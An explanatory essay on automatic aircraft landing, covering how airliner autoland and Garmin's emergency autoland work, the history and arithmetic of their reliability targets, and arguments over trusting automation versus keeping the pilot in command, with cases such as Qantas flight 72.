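# Trust in automatic aircraft landing, and the rules proposed for intelligent algorithms

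## How an aircraft lands itself

Autoland is an airliner function that flies the final approach, lands the aircraft and steers it along the runway while the crew supervises. An ordinary autopilot only holds or changes the aircraft's path as the crew has instructed, and on most flights the pilots switch it off and land by hand. Airlines have used automatic landing since the 1960s, mainly to reach airports that fog would otherwise close. Since 2020, some small aircraft have carried a different function, emergency autoland, which chooses an airport and lands there when no pilot aboard is able to fly.

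Both functions raise the question of when an automated system that makes safety-critical decisions deserves trust, and what rules should bind the system and the people who oversee it. The question applies beyond aviation, but landing is a good case to start from because the task has a definite end, airlines have decades of experience with it, and regulators have defined in writing how the work is divided between the machine and the crew.

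### From ten miles out to taxi speed

An airliner flying at 140 knots in fog, ten nautical miles from the runway and about 3,200 feet above it, will touch down in a little over four minutes. The crew has already compared the reported wind and visibility with the aircraft's limits, made sure that no fault on board rules out an automatic landing, tuned the receivers to the runway's radio beams and armed the autopilots to follow them. The beams usually come from an instrument landing system (ILS). A newer alternative, GLS, uses satellite positions that a ground station corrects, and Airbus' *Autoland Tests* (2023) lists both as signals that autoland can use.

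The localizer, a row of antennas beyond the far end of the runway, provides sideways guidance. It transmits two tones, at 90 and 150 hertz, whose relative strength changes with the angle from the runway's centreline, where they are equal. The aircraft's receiver compares the tones and the autopilot turns until they match, which pilots call capturing the localizer. The glideslope guides the aircraft's height in the same way. Its antenna stands beside the runway near the touchdown point, and its tones are equal along a line that rises from there at about three degrees. An aircraft in level flight meets that line from below, and the autopilot then lowers the nose and follows it down. An automatic throttle holds the speed while the crew extends the flaps and landing gear.

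Following the glideslope all the way down would fly the aircraft into the ground at a steady three degrees, so in the last moments the system needs its exact height. It gets this from a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground below. At roughly 50 feet the system raises the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. It closes the throttles and, in a crosswind, uses the rudder to swing the nose, which has been pointing partly into the wind, into line with the runway. The wheels should touch down between 60 and 823 metres past the start of the runway, according to the certification limits in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Easy Access Rules for All-Weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022).

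The aircraft is now on the ground at well over 100 knots, possibly with nothing visible through the windscreen. The localizer still marks the centreline, and the system steers along it with the rudder while the brakes slow the aircraft. Many airliners also brake automatically, which EASA considers useful but does not require. At taxi speed the crew disconnects the autopilot and steers off the runway.

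Two pilots watch all of this. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-SPA* (2022), which is guidance for airlines that fly in low visibility, states that the system's monitoring devices are better than a pilot at detecting a failure. The pilots watch so that they know precisely what the aircraft is doing and are ready to act. On most low-visibility approaches, the critical moment is the decision height, which an automatic voice calls out. By then the pilot must have seen enough of the lights or the runway to judge that the aircraft is in the right place and on a safe path. Otherwise the crew goes around, breaking off the approach and climbing away. An aircraft on a three-degree path at 140 knots sinks about 12 feet a second, so at a decision height of 100 feet it is about eight seconds from the runway.

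### Categories of approach, and what happens when something breaks

Aviation authorities sort these approaches by decision height and by runway visual range, the distance at which a pilot can see the runway's markings or lights. The first two categories below follow the UK's *Definitions for terms used in Annexes II to VIII* (2022), and the Category III figures are EASA's.

| Approach | Decision height | Lowest visual range |
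|---|---|---|
| Category I | 200 ft or more | 550 m |
| Category II | 100 ft to just under 200 ft | 300 m |
| Category III, no automatic steering on the runway required | 50 to 99 ft | 175 m |
| Category III, fail-passive steering on the runway | below 50 ft, or none | 125 m |
| Category III, fail-operational steering on the runway | below 50 ft, or none | 75 m |

Older manuals split Category III into A, B and C. EASA has dropped the split, and Europe never used IIIC, which would have allowed landings with no visibility limit. The categories describe the conditions, not the technology, so a crew may use autoland on a clear day, and a pilot with suitable guidance on a head-up display can land by hand in some Category III weather.

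"Fail-passive" and "fail-operational" describe how an automatic landing system responds to a single failure. When a fail-passive system fails, the aircraft stays in trim and on its path, but the automatic landing ends and the pilot has to take control. A system with two autopilots that check each other is fail-passive. If they disagree, there is no way to tell which is wrong, so the system disconnects. A fail-operational system can complete the approach, flare and landing with its remaining equipment. It typically has three autopilots, or two that each have their own monitor. After losing one, it becomes fail-passive, and the pilot would have to land the aircraft if another failure occurred.

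Decision heights follow from this. At 50 feet or more, EASA accepts a fail-passive landing system because the pilot will have seen something of the runway before committing to land and can take over by hand. Below 50 feet, the landing system must be fail-operational and the aircraft must be able to go around automatically. With no decision height, the wheels may touch before either pilot has seen the runway. The same reasoning explains the last two rows of the table. Pilots need to see 125 metres ahead to keep the aircraft straight if a failure could leave them to steer on the runway, but only 75 metres if the automatic steering would keep working after the failure.

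Fail-operational aircraft also have an alert height, normally between 100 and 300 feet. If one of the duplicated systems fails above it, the crew goes around, unless the aircraft can use a higher decision height instead. If the failure comes below it, the crew ignores the failure and lands. This makes sense only if a second failure in the last few seconds is very improbable, which the manufacturer has to demonstrate before certification.

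### Where autoland stops being reliable

Regulators approve autoland for particular winds, runways and aircraft conditions. A Boeing 747-400, for example, may land automatically with up to 25 knots of headwind or crosswind but only 10 of tailwind. Airbus aircraft can land automatically with one engine out. In *Automatic Landings in Daily Operation*, a 2011 article in Airbus' safety magazine, Norden adds limits that crews may overlook, such as the altitude of the airfield, the slope of the runway and the angle of the glideslope. A fault earlier in the flight can also restrict the automatic landings the aircraft may make.

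This kind of autoland also works only at runways where ground equipment provides a suitable beam. The European Commission quotes a member of IMBALS, a project to guide airliners to the runway by camera, as saying that only 60 percent of airports served by Airbus aircraft have ILS. The figure may be unreliable, because the same account includes the claim that pilots take control on every ILS final approach, which is wrong for certified autoland.

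Aircraft and vehicles near the antennas reflect the signal and bend even a good beam. In fog, the airport therefore starts low-visibility procedures, which keep traffic out of the sensitive areas. In fine weather it usually does not, and Norden tells crews to treat a Category III runway as Category I whenever the procedures are not in force.

Norden describes a crew who practised an automatic landing at New York's JFK airport in clear weather. The crosswind was about 22 knots, just inside the 23-knot limit for their Airbus A340-500, and the approach was too fast. Another jet took off from the same runway as they descended through the last 200 feet, and the localizer signal was slightly off. After touchdown the aircraft veered left and hit two runway edge lights before the pilots had it under control. The damage was scraped paint. In Singapore the localizer signal went bad at 300 feet. A red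 warning lit up at about 200 feet, and the crew, who could see the runway, landed by hand. In Taipei the touchdown was fine, but the aircraft then wandered left and right until the crew took over. Norden concludes from Taipei that an automatic landing is not complete until the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed.

Bad signals contributed to all three cases, and at JFK so did a poor approach at the edge of the wind limit. He reports no broken autopilot in any of them. A crew therefore relies on the antennas, airport traffic and its own preparation as well as the aircraft.

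Norden cites a European airline that recorded 725 automatic landings over three years and counted five approaches as unsuccessful, a technical success rate of 99.3 percent. None of the five had significant consequences. The figures come from an aircraft manufacturer's magazine, and 725 landings are far too few to estimate how often a disaster would happen. But the figures do show that interruptions are uncommon and usually mild.

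Most landings are still manual. In *Q&A With a Pilot* (Kramer, 2013), airline pilot Patrick Smith said that pilots make more than 99 percent of landings by hand and that he saw only a few automatic ones a year. This is the best figure available, but it is one pilot's old estimate, and the true share must vary a lot between airlines that fly to foggy airports and those that fly to sunny ones. Norden would like crews to use autoland more widely, for instance after a tiring night flight, when a low sun is in line with the runway, or when one of the two pilots has fallen ill.

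### Emergency autoland

Small aircraft often have only one pilot, and emergency autoland exists to land the aircraft if that pilot falls ill. The first three types to carry it, certified in 2020, were the Piper M600, the Daher TBM 940 and the Cirrus Vision Jet, all with equipment from the avionics company Garmin. An emergency autoland system landed an aircraft in Colorado in December 2025.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes three ways to activate the system. A passenger or a pilot in distress can press a button. The system can also start by itself after erratic flying. It first steadies the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds, then takes over if nobody does. Finally, it can start after an automatic emergency descent, again after checking for a response.

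It must then choose where to land, which no airliner autoland does. Franklin (2021) explains in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for EASA, that the system considers airports within 200 nautical miles and weighs runway length and width, distance, fuel, terrain and weather. Only airports with a published satellite-based approach qualify, because the aircraft navigates by GPS and needs no beam from the runway. The FAA adds that the system favors airports with a control tower.

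Meanwhile it sends the emergency code to air traffic radar and broadcasts a Mayday in a synthetic voice. Twenty-five seconds after activation, a second message gives the aircraft's position, the chosen airport and runway, and the minutes remaining. Passengers get updates from screens and spoken announcements, and can talk to controllers themselves. Near the airport, the aircraft joins the approach, descends, flares, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down its engine or engines. It stays on the runway and transmits a warning that the runway is blocked.

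The system does not check notices of closed runways, avoid other traffic or follow a controller's instructions. It cannot detect people or equipment on the runway, and it may land against the flow of other aircraft. If it loses GPS, the aircraft flies straight on and does not attempt to land until the signal returns. The crew and controllers handle all these matters on an airline flight, and a system with such gaps would be unacceptable as a replacement for them. Here, though, the alternative is an aircraft that nobody aboard can land. Franklin states that the system is for emergencies only and is not approved for normal flight. A pilot who recovers can switch it off and take back control.

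### Trust, and the person in the loop

Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a system for something that matters without checking every step. A system is trustworthy if it does the job dependably under stated conditions, which engineers call its operating domain. People may trust a poor system or refuse a good one. Trust is calibrated when people's reliance on a system matches how dependable it is in the situation at hand. A captain with calibrated trust would let autoland bring the aircraft into fog on a protected Category III runway, but would be much quicker to disconnect it on a sunny day with a jet taking off ahead, when the radio beam is less dependable.

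A human is "in the loop" if the system needs them to act before it can proceed, as when a pilot lands by hand. A human "on the loop" watches and can intervene, like the crew of an airliner landing with no decision height. A human "out of the loop" does neither, like an unconscious pilot under emergency autoland. An ordinary automatic landing with a decision height is a mixed case. The rules require the pilot to decide whether to continue, so formally the pilot is in the loop. But if the pilot is distracted and does nothing, the aircraft still lands, so in practice the pilot is only on the loop.

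People can agree on all of this and still draw different conclusions. Some hold that a system proven within known limits should be trusted within them, and that the crew's main job is to keep it there. Others insist that the pilot must stay in command, because no designer foresees everything and a person has to be able to overrule the machine. Still others argue that nobody should count on a person to catch the rare failure, because people are bad at supervising equipment that almost never fails.

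## The view that a proven system should be trusted within its limits

An airline pilot qualifies to land in fog by training and passing checks, and repeats both at intervals. No authority asks the pilot to show that the chance of a fatal mistake is below a stated number, and it is hard to see how a pilot could show it. British regulators did require this of automatic landing, and by 1963 they had set the limit at one fatal accident in ten million landings.

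People who would trust a proven system within its limits think that trust should follow demonstrated performance, and that a machine can demonstrate its performance in ways a person cannot. Two aircraft with the same landing system respond to the same beam and wind in nearly the same way, so test landings in one are evidence about the other. Engineers can also list the system's parts and work out what happens when each one fails. The Air Current, an aviation news publication, contrasts a system that performs repeatably within its certified limits with a human pilot "who might be having a good day or an exceptionally bad one".

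The manufacturer also documents the system's limits, so a captain can check before the approach whether the landing falls within them. If it does, a captain who lands by hand because it feels safer is exchanging a known risk for an unknown one. This argument depends on where the figure of one in ten million came from and how anyone could show that a system met it.

### One in ten million

The British government formed the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) in 1945 and 1946, after a war in which bombers often returned to fogbound airfields. Its researchers soon decided that a fully automatic landing was the most promising solution. The radio beams of the time could guide an aircraft down to only about 200 feet. BLEU therefore laid mile-long cables on either side of the runway, using their signals to mark the centreline, and built a radio altimeter that could detect a two-foot difference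 in height. It demonstrated the complete system in July 1950. Better antennas later made the beams accurate enough to replace the cables, which most airports had no room for.

By October 1958 BLEU had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings. John Charnley, its superintendent, claimed the following year that the system landed more precisely than pilots and could land when they could not. Some people thought this record showed that the system could be trusted. In his 1963 article *Fog Landings for Airliners*, Stewart, a former test pilot, urged airlines to stop hesitating. He had tried BLEU's system in a Canberra jet and found the flare beautifully smooth, and he knew of no serious accident in "hundreds of thousands" of experimental fog landings. That total seems very high compared with BLEU's own count five years earlier. Accurate landings by working equipment also do not show how often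 the equipment fails, and BLEU's early system had only one channel, with no backup.

The Air Registration Board, which certified British airliners, set a standard for failures. *The necessity for all weather operations*, a 1969 report of an address by O. B. St John, then BLEU's superintendent, attributes the target to the Board, although histories of automatic landing sometimes leave the impression that BLEU chose it.

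*Aircraft system safety*, a doctoral thesis from City University, reconstructs how the Board set its reliability target. In the late 1950s, companies developing automatic landing asked the Board how reliable their systems had to be. The Board's records showed about one accident from all causes in every million flying hours. Failures of aircraft systems contributed to about a tenth of these accidents, or one in every ten million hours, and the Board told the companies to do better than that. It based the target on aviation's existing safety record because it wanted the new equipment to be safer than the old, and it did not claim to have worked out how much risk a passenger ought to accept.

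The thesis gives these rates per flying hour, but the engineers who had to meet the target measured them per landing. Several of these engineers spoke at a symposium in Atlantic City in September 1963, where American and British manufacturers described different plans. *Category II Landing Approach System for Turbojet Aircraft* (Saul and Wilson, 1963) presented the Douglas company's design for the DC-9, which had a single autopilot, with the two pilots and their separate instruments as the backup. Douglas relied on the pilots as much as possible, partly to save money on equipment. Its system guided the aircraft down only to 100 feet, where the pilot had to see the runway or go around.

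The British Aircraft Corporation wanted its One-Eleven to be able to land automatically. In the company's paper, Webber and Page gave the target as a risk of a fatal accident of no more than one in ten million when using the landing system. They admitted that nobody could demonstrate this in practice before the aircraft entered service, so they proposed to show it by a rigorous analysis of possible faults. As a precaution, airlines would first use the system in better weather than it was built for, and regulators would lower the weather limits as experience accumulated.

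This was still going on six years later, when St John described Tridents and VC10s landing automatically in good visibility on scheduled flights to build up the experience the Board wanted before it would let them do so in fog. He called the target "a higher level than yet attained". The rules were also unfinished. Mayes (1968), in *Autolanding and Safety*, found the requirements for blind landing only in technical notes and working drafts, and attributed this to the Board's reluctance to invent arbitrary rules for such a new operation.

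British authorities cleared the Trident for Category III landings in 1972. BLEU had developed the method, but St John said that its research dealt mainly with performance and that reliability was largely the manufacturers' job, so the manufacturers also deserve credit for meeting the safety target. Meeting it meant persuading the regulator with analysis, tests and a cautious start. By 1980 the Trident fleet had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service. That record is impressive, but it could not have proved on its own that the target was met, because at the permitted rate even 200 times as many landings would be expected to produce only one fatal accident.

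### What the proof consists of today

Engineers now quote a figure of one catastrophic event in a billion flight hours for airliners. This figure applies to each type of system failure that could destroy the aircraft, while the old target of one accident in ten million hours covered all of them together. According to *Aircraft system safety*, the British and French engineers who designed Concorde in the 1960s assumed that there were about 100 such failures. Dividing the old target equally among them allows each to cause one accident in a billion hours.

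Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* reaches the same limit of one in a billion from different statistics. It starts with four accidents per million hours in the 1970s and attributes a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which makes four in ten million hours. The target of one in ten million was meant to improve on that. Vertical also assumes 100 dangerous failures, which leaves each a limit of one in a billion hours. Because the starting figures differ by a factor of four, the limit is better understood as a round number meant to improve on the past than as a precise measurement of acceptable risk.

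The intention behind it is that catastrophic system failures "should virtually never occur in the whole fleet life", as Lloyd and Tye wrote in a 1982 book quoted in a message in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a discussion among safety engineers. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 50,000 hours accumulates 50 million hours. A failure that occurs once in a billion hours would have about a one-in-twenty chance of ever happening in that fleet.

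Automatic landing must also meet EASA's touchdown limits. With very rare exceptions, all landings must fall inside the permitted 763 metres, including those in gusts and tailwinds, with heavy and light aircraft, and with slightly bent radio beams. A test pilot cannot arrange all these combinations, so manufacturers simulate large numbers of landings and use a smaller number of real ones to check that the simulator behaves like the aircraft. To guard against failures, the established standards call for two or three sets of autopilots, radio altimeters and navigation equipment, according to The Air Current.

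Engineers have combined simulation, flight tests and failure analysis since the target was set. For the VC10, they ran the real autopilot on a ground rig that reproduced the aircraft's controls, and recorded how close it came to disconnecting itself unnecessarily. They made the same recordings in a test aircraft. Smiths, which developed the Trident's system, used a slow, forgiving piston aircraft for large numbers of landings and a Comet jet to study flight at high speed and altitude.

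The failure analysis was the hardest part. In another of the 1963 papers, Howard, whose company Elliott built the VC10's equipment, wrote that a complete analysis had become virtually impossible because the number of possible combinations of failures was astronomical. His solution was to give each of the VC10's two autopilots a second set of circuits, the monitor, which calculated the same commands separately. If the two sets of circuits disagreed by more than a fixed amount, that autopilot disconnected and the other one took over. The engineers did not need to know every way the circuits could fail, because a fault in one set would produce a disagreement whatever its cause. They had to analyse in detail only the places where a single fault could affect both sets at once.

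The autopilot and its monitor had separate power supplies and connectors, with an insulating barrier where their wires shared a duct. The two measured airspeed through separate probes, so that ice or an insect in one could not distort both readings. The device that compared the autopilot with its monitor was built to disconnect the autopilot if the device itself broke.

But the more independent the two sides were, the more often small, harmless differences between them would disconnect a healthy autopilot. One motion sensor caused this so often that the designers fed its signal to both sides. Comparing the two sides could then not catch a fault in that sensor, but the designers accepted this after tests with every type of failure they could think of gave acceptable results.

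### Why shared causes dominate

An illustrative calculation, with invented failure rates, shows why Howard's team worried so much about the connections between channels. Suppose that a landing system has three channels and needs two of them to agree. Each fails on average once in 10,000 hours. The part of the landing in which a failure could be fatal lasts 30 seconds, or 1/120 of an hour. The chance that a particular channel fails in that time is

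1/10,000 × 1/120 ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in 1.2 million. If every such failure killed people, a system with one channel would miss the British target by a factor of eight.

With three channels, two have to fail. There are three possible pairs, so if the failures are independent, the chance of losing the system is

3 × (8.3 × 10⁻⁷)² ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻¹²,

or about one in 480 billion. This is far better than anyone requires, and too good to be believed.

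Now suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that strikes all three channels at once, such as a loss of common power or the same design mistake in each. The chance of losing the system becomes

0.01 × 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻⁹,

or about one in 120 million. The system still meets the target of one in ten million, but the risk is 4,000 times what it was when the failures were independent. Nearly all of it now comes from the shared causes, and a fourth channel would hardly help. Independent failures would become the greater danger only if shared causes accounted for fewer than one failure in 400,000.

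A failure that nobody notices is worse still. If one of the three channels has already failed when the approach begins, the loss of either of the other two is enough, and the chance rises to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, twice the risk with a single channel. Howard called these failures dormant and searched for them. For example, a switch in the VC10's pitch control could weld shut without any immediate effect. His team arranged the circuit so that the next time the pilots engaged the autopilot, their pitch wheels would stop working and they would report it.

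Anyone deciding whether to trust such a system should therefore ask what its channels have in common before asking how many there are. They all follow the same radio beam, for example, so extra autopilots would also have followed the disturbed beams in Norden's three incidents. This is why the proof that the system is safe depends on the airport's low-visibility procedures as much as on the equipment on board.

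### Why emergency autoland could meet a lower standard

In October 1999 a Learjet flew on for nearly four hours while its crew did not respond to controllers, then crashed in South Dakota, killing the golfer Payne Stewart and five other people. Investigators concluded that a loss of cabin pressure had incapacitated the pilots. The accident inspired Garmin to develop emergency autoland, which does not meet the airliner standard.

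Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation business, told The Air Current that the one-in-a-billion target would have made the system too expensive for many of the small aircraft it was meant for. These aircraft also use many airports that lack the equipment for a Category III landing. But expense alone is a poor reason to accept less safety. Webber and Page faced the same problem in 1963, when automatic landing equipment could add nine or ten percent to the price of a short-haul jet, compared with three or four percent for a long-range one. They held that the short-haul jet had to meet the same standard, and perhaps a higher one, because it would make more landings.

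Garmin had a better argument for its system, which takes over when no pilot is able to fly. Straub called this situation "post-catastrophic", because the people aboard will probably die unless something else lands the aircraft. The FAA and EASA broadly accepted this argument but still required a long analysis of possible failures and an extensive flight test campaign. Garmin began flight tests in 2014, made its first fully automatic landing in early 2016 and obtained certification in 2020.

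Emergency autoland could save most flights whose pilot is incapacitated and still be far too dangerous to replace a healthy pilot. Suppose, for illustration, that the system fails fatally once in 1,000 uses, and that nine flights in ten end fatally when nobody aboard can fly. Of 1,000 such flights, 900 would end in a fatal accident without the system and one with it. Suppose also that an able pilot has a fatal accident once in a million landings. If pilots used the system for every landing, a million landings would produce 1,000 fatal accidents instead of one.

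The break-even point is a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident with the pilot landing the aircraft. On an ordinary day, the pilot's risk is far lower. It could exceed that threshold for a pilot who is short of oxygen or struggling with failed instruments in icy cloud, although nobody can work out the figure in flight.

A passenger beside a slumped pilot has to decide whether to press the button without knowing if the pilot will recover. If the chance that the pilot cannot land is *q*, the risk is about 0.9*q* without pressing the button and 0.001 with pressing it, so pressing is safer when *q* is above about one in 900. On these assumptions, the passenger should press it on even a slight suspicion that the pilot cannot land. It therefore makes sense that anyone aboard can press the button, and that the system can start by itself if the pilot does not respond.

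The real failure rate may be much better or worse than one in 1,000. The system made its first landing outside testing only in December 2025, so there is no service record to estimate it from. Straub declined to tell The Air Current which requirements the regulators had relaxed or how strict a standard the software had to meet, and the FAA gave no specifics either. This is a difficulty for the view that trust should follow demonstrated performance, because the public has to take the regulators' word that the standard for emergency autoland was high enough, whereas airliner autoland has a published target.

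The ban on using emergency autoland in normal flight fits the argument, because the system lacks some abilities that airliners must have, such as going around if the approach goes wrong. Reliable Robotics, a company that wants its autopilot to land small aircraft on ordinary flights, says it is designing to the existing autoland standards, because it cannot argue that the alternative is a crash.

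Small-aircraft pilots already know a device of this kind, the whole-aircraft parachute. The manufacturer Cirrus introduced one in 1998 and credits it with saving 270 lives since its first real use in 2002. A parachute descent would be a terrible way to end a normal flight, and pilots have argued over some cases in which the aircraft might have landed safely without it. But the parachute's record is meaningful only when compared with what would have happened otherwise.

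Emergency autoland has spread quickly. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* reported more than 2,000 equipped aircraft in June 2026. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reported more than 2,500 by October, across more than 15 models. Nearly 250 of those were older aircraft whose owners had retrofitted the system. It reached piston aircraft in 2025 and twin-engine jets in 2026.

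Garmin's figure of 2,500 is probably about right, since a manufacturer knows how many systems it has sold, but it is weak evidence that anyone should trust them. Several aircraft makers include emergency autoland as standard, so some owners got it without choosing it. Installations that nobody has used in an emergency also add no evidence that the system works in one.

### Conditions that nobody foresaw

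A certificate covers the conditions that engineers and regulators thought of. All the probabilities above depend on a list of possible failures and estimates of how often each occurs. Leaving a failure off the list amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Critics of the trust-the-system view can fairly say that accidents caused by these unlisted failures are the ones worth worrying about.

*Aircraft system safety* cites a study of 728 accidents between 1985 and 2004, each of which could have been prevented by removing a single cause. Design was that cause in 47 of them, and preventing those 47 would have saved at least 3,303 lives. The study shows that certified designs can contain fatal mistakes, but it covers all kinds of aircraft design, so it does not show that automatic landing is dangerous. According to the thesis, manufacturers also often rely on old or incomplete reliability data,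 and reports of failures in service do not reliably reach the companies that made the parts. A calculated risk of one in a billion may therefore rest on component failure rates that nobody has checked against experience.

In the first real use of emergency autoland, two conscious pilots in Colorado left the system switched on, a situation Garmin had not planned for. Garmin had designed it to work with nobody at the controls and had thought less about what an able pilot might want from it.

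Defenders of proven systems have a good partial answer in Howard's comparator. It reacted to disagreement between the channels, so nobody had to foresee why one might fail. A well-designed system can survive many surprises this way, as long as they affect only one channel. Starting in good weather and lowering the limits gradually also gives surprises a chance to appear while the crew can still see the runway. Manufacturers can also change the design afterwards. Garmin says it is learning from the Colorado landing, and the FAA has said it may update training and procedures.

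Supporters of this view can also point out that pilots have the same problem with unforeseen situations. Pilots train for the emergencies that instructors have thought of, and some handle others badly. A fair comparison would look at how machines and pilots each perform in situations for which nobody prepared them, without assuming that pilots always improvise brilliantly. The certification figures do not measure this.

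The view is therefore reasonable for conditions that the crew can check before the approach. But the aircraft may leave its proven conditions without anyone noticing. At JFK the system followed a disturbed beam as it would have followed a good one, so somebody had to realise that the evidence for autoland no longer applied to that landing.

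## The view that the pilot must stay in command

When the localizer signal went bad in Singapore, the crew could see the runway and landed by hand. People who want the pilot to stay in command think the crew should be able to take over during every automatic landing. They argue that designers cannot foresee every situation, so somebody aboard must be able to handle the ones the designers missed. The pilot is also responsible for the flight, and it is unfair to blame captains for a landing they had no power to stop. It is dangerous, too, if the person who sees the problem cannot act on it.

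Billings, a NASA researcher, made a detailed case for this view in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). His former assistant Dekker writes in *Human-centred automation for ATM* that Billings was one of the main people behind the US system for reporting aviation incidents in confidence. Billings accepted that automation could already do nearly all the continuous work of controlling an aircraft. But he argued that the weather changes, and that both aircraft and automation can fail in ways nobody predicted. His examples of aircraft failures included a DC-10 with a catastrophic engine failure and a 737 whose fuselage gave way over Hawaii.

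Billings thought people cope better with such events because they can pick out a signal from noise, reason when uncertain, and use old experience to solve a new problem, while computers could do this only in narrow, well-understood fields. He was describing the computers of 1991, so this part of his argument may weaken as computers improve, though his argument about responsibility does not depend on the technology.

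### Final authority

US flight rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of those rules as far as necessary, but must explain in writing afterwards if the FAA asks. A captain with smoke in the cabin can turn towards the nearest airport without waiting for permission. Billings called this authority essentially unlimited.

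A legal rule alone cannot ensure that a captain is able to stop an automatic landing. That depends on how engineers designed the controls. Billings offered seven principles to guide them, and each has consequences for autoland.

He began with the demand that the pilot be in command. An autoland system therefore has to let the pilot disconnect it or go around, and must not leave the aircraft in a condition the pilot could not handle if the system failed. A fail-passive system achieves this when the pilot can see the runway. A landing with no decision height is harder to reconcile with the principle, because the pilot may be unable to finish it safely by hand. Being in command then amounts to being able to abandon the landing.

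Billings held that pilots must be involved to command effectively, meaning they must have relevant work to do throughout the flight. He distinguished management by consent, in which the automation waits for approval before each phase, from management by exception, in which it continues unless the pilot objects. Autoland works largely by exception, because the aircraft lands if the pilot does nothing at the decision height. Under management by consent, it would go around unless the pilot confirmed the landing. That would guard against a distracted crew but cause some needless go-arounds. Billings admitted, however, that nobody yet knew how to stop pilots from consenting out of habit.

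To stay involved, the pilot must also be informed. During an automatic landing, the crew needs to know how far the aircraft is from the centre of the beam, whether the flare has begun, and whether a failure has left the system fail-passive. Billings warned that too much information could be as dangerous as too little, so an autoland display should leave out whatever the crew does not need in the last few hundred feet.

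The pilot must be able to monitor the automation. The JFK incident showed that, for autoland, this requires evidence from outside the autopilots. Billings also insisted that automation must never fail silently, and he considered fail-passive systems a particular hazard. If one disconnects while the aircraft is flying steadily, nothing changes at first, and the crew may not realise that nobody is in control. Autopilots therefore usually give a visual and an audible warning when they disconnect.

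Pilots can spot a fault only if they know how the automation normally behaves, so it must be predictable. Billings mentioned autopilots that occasionally turned away from the runway when they should have captured the localizer. A crew can catch that error because it knows which way the aircraft ought to turn. The crew would have much more trouble with a system that flew each approach a little differently without showing why.

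Billings's sixth principle is that automation must also monitor pilots. For instance, an autoland system could warn a crew that had set the flaps wrongly. Emergency autoland goes further and takes over if the pilot stops responding.

Finally, the people and machines involved must each have information about what the others are going to do. Controllers who know that a crew is practising an automatic landing in clear weather can keep departing jets from disturbing the localizer signal. Emergency autoland only partly meets this requirement, because it announces what it will do but cannot interpret a controller's reply.

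### Limits that pilots can and cannot override

On older aircraft, cables or hydraulics connect the pilot's controls to the movable surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces. Engineers can program the computers to prevent the aircraft from stalling or banking too steeply, whatever the pilot does with the controls.

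Manufacturers disagreed about how firm these limits should be. The Airbus A320 has fixed limits on bank, pitch and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Its pilots can exceed them only by switching off parts of the flight control computers or by flying too low for some of the limits to apply. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 has softer limits, which a pilot can override by pushing or pulling harder. Fighter designers had already split in the same way, with fixed limits in the American F-16 and softer ones in the Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27.

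Billings preferred soft limits. He argued that a fixed limit puts the designer in ultimate command while leaving the pilot responsible for the flight. He cited several cases in which pilots exceeded the permitted forces on an aircraft and nearly always recovered it, though with damage. Fixed limits would have prevented those manoeuvres. He also cited an airliner that had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision. That example is weaker, because the fixed limits on an A320 allow it to bank to 67 degrees. A fixed limit restricts pilots very little if the designer sets it well beyond what they normally need.

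Supporters of fixed limits can reply that the limits help in an emergency. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead can pull the stick fully back and get nearly all the lift the wing can provide, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to stalling. A frightened pilot could pull past a soft limit and stall. Billings conceded that such emergencies are so rare that evidence for either design is hard to obtain.

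### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigators, the autopilot disconnected and the crew received many warnings, most of them false. Two minutes later, a command suddenly pitched the nose down. It lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder drop followed within three minutes. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, 12 of them seriously.

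The false readings included the angle of attack. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the flight control computers lower the nose to prevent a stall. They normally compared the readings from all three units and used the average of the first two. If one of those two strayed far from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead. This worked very well for most errors. But the faulty unit sent several spikes, and when two came 1.2 seconds apart, the computers could use the false value. They lowered the nose when there was no stall to prevent, although the other two units were working normally.

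The accident supports the claim that designers cannot foresee everything. Airbus had looked for design errors with peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations, but did not find the gap. The engineers had followed the same idea as Howard's comparator in the VC10, and the computers did detect the disagreement between the units, but the rule for what to do next was mistaken.

Flight 72 also shows that a pilot may gain little by disconnecting the autopilot, which was already off when the nose dropped. The commands that lowered the nose came from the computers between the pilots' controls and the control surfaces, and those computers keep working when a pilot flies by hand.

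It is much less clear that a soft limit would have prevented the injuries, because the pilots would have had to recognise the command as false and overcome it in under two seconds. Their contribution is easier to see after the first drop, when they returned the aircraft to its altitude, worked through the failure messages, and diverted to Learmonth because they feared another drop. They landed 50 minutes after the first one. The ATSB judged their response timely and appropriate.

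People who would trust a proven system can cite the same accident to support their view. It was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, and Airbus then redesigned the software to prevent another. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous, one step below catastrophic, and found that it was rare enough to meet the certification standard. The same computers may also have prevented stalls during those hours, which would have left no accident to investigate, so one accident cannot settle whether fixed limits do more harm than good.

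### What crews put right on ordinary flights

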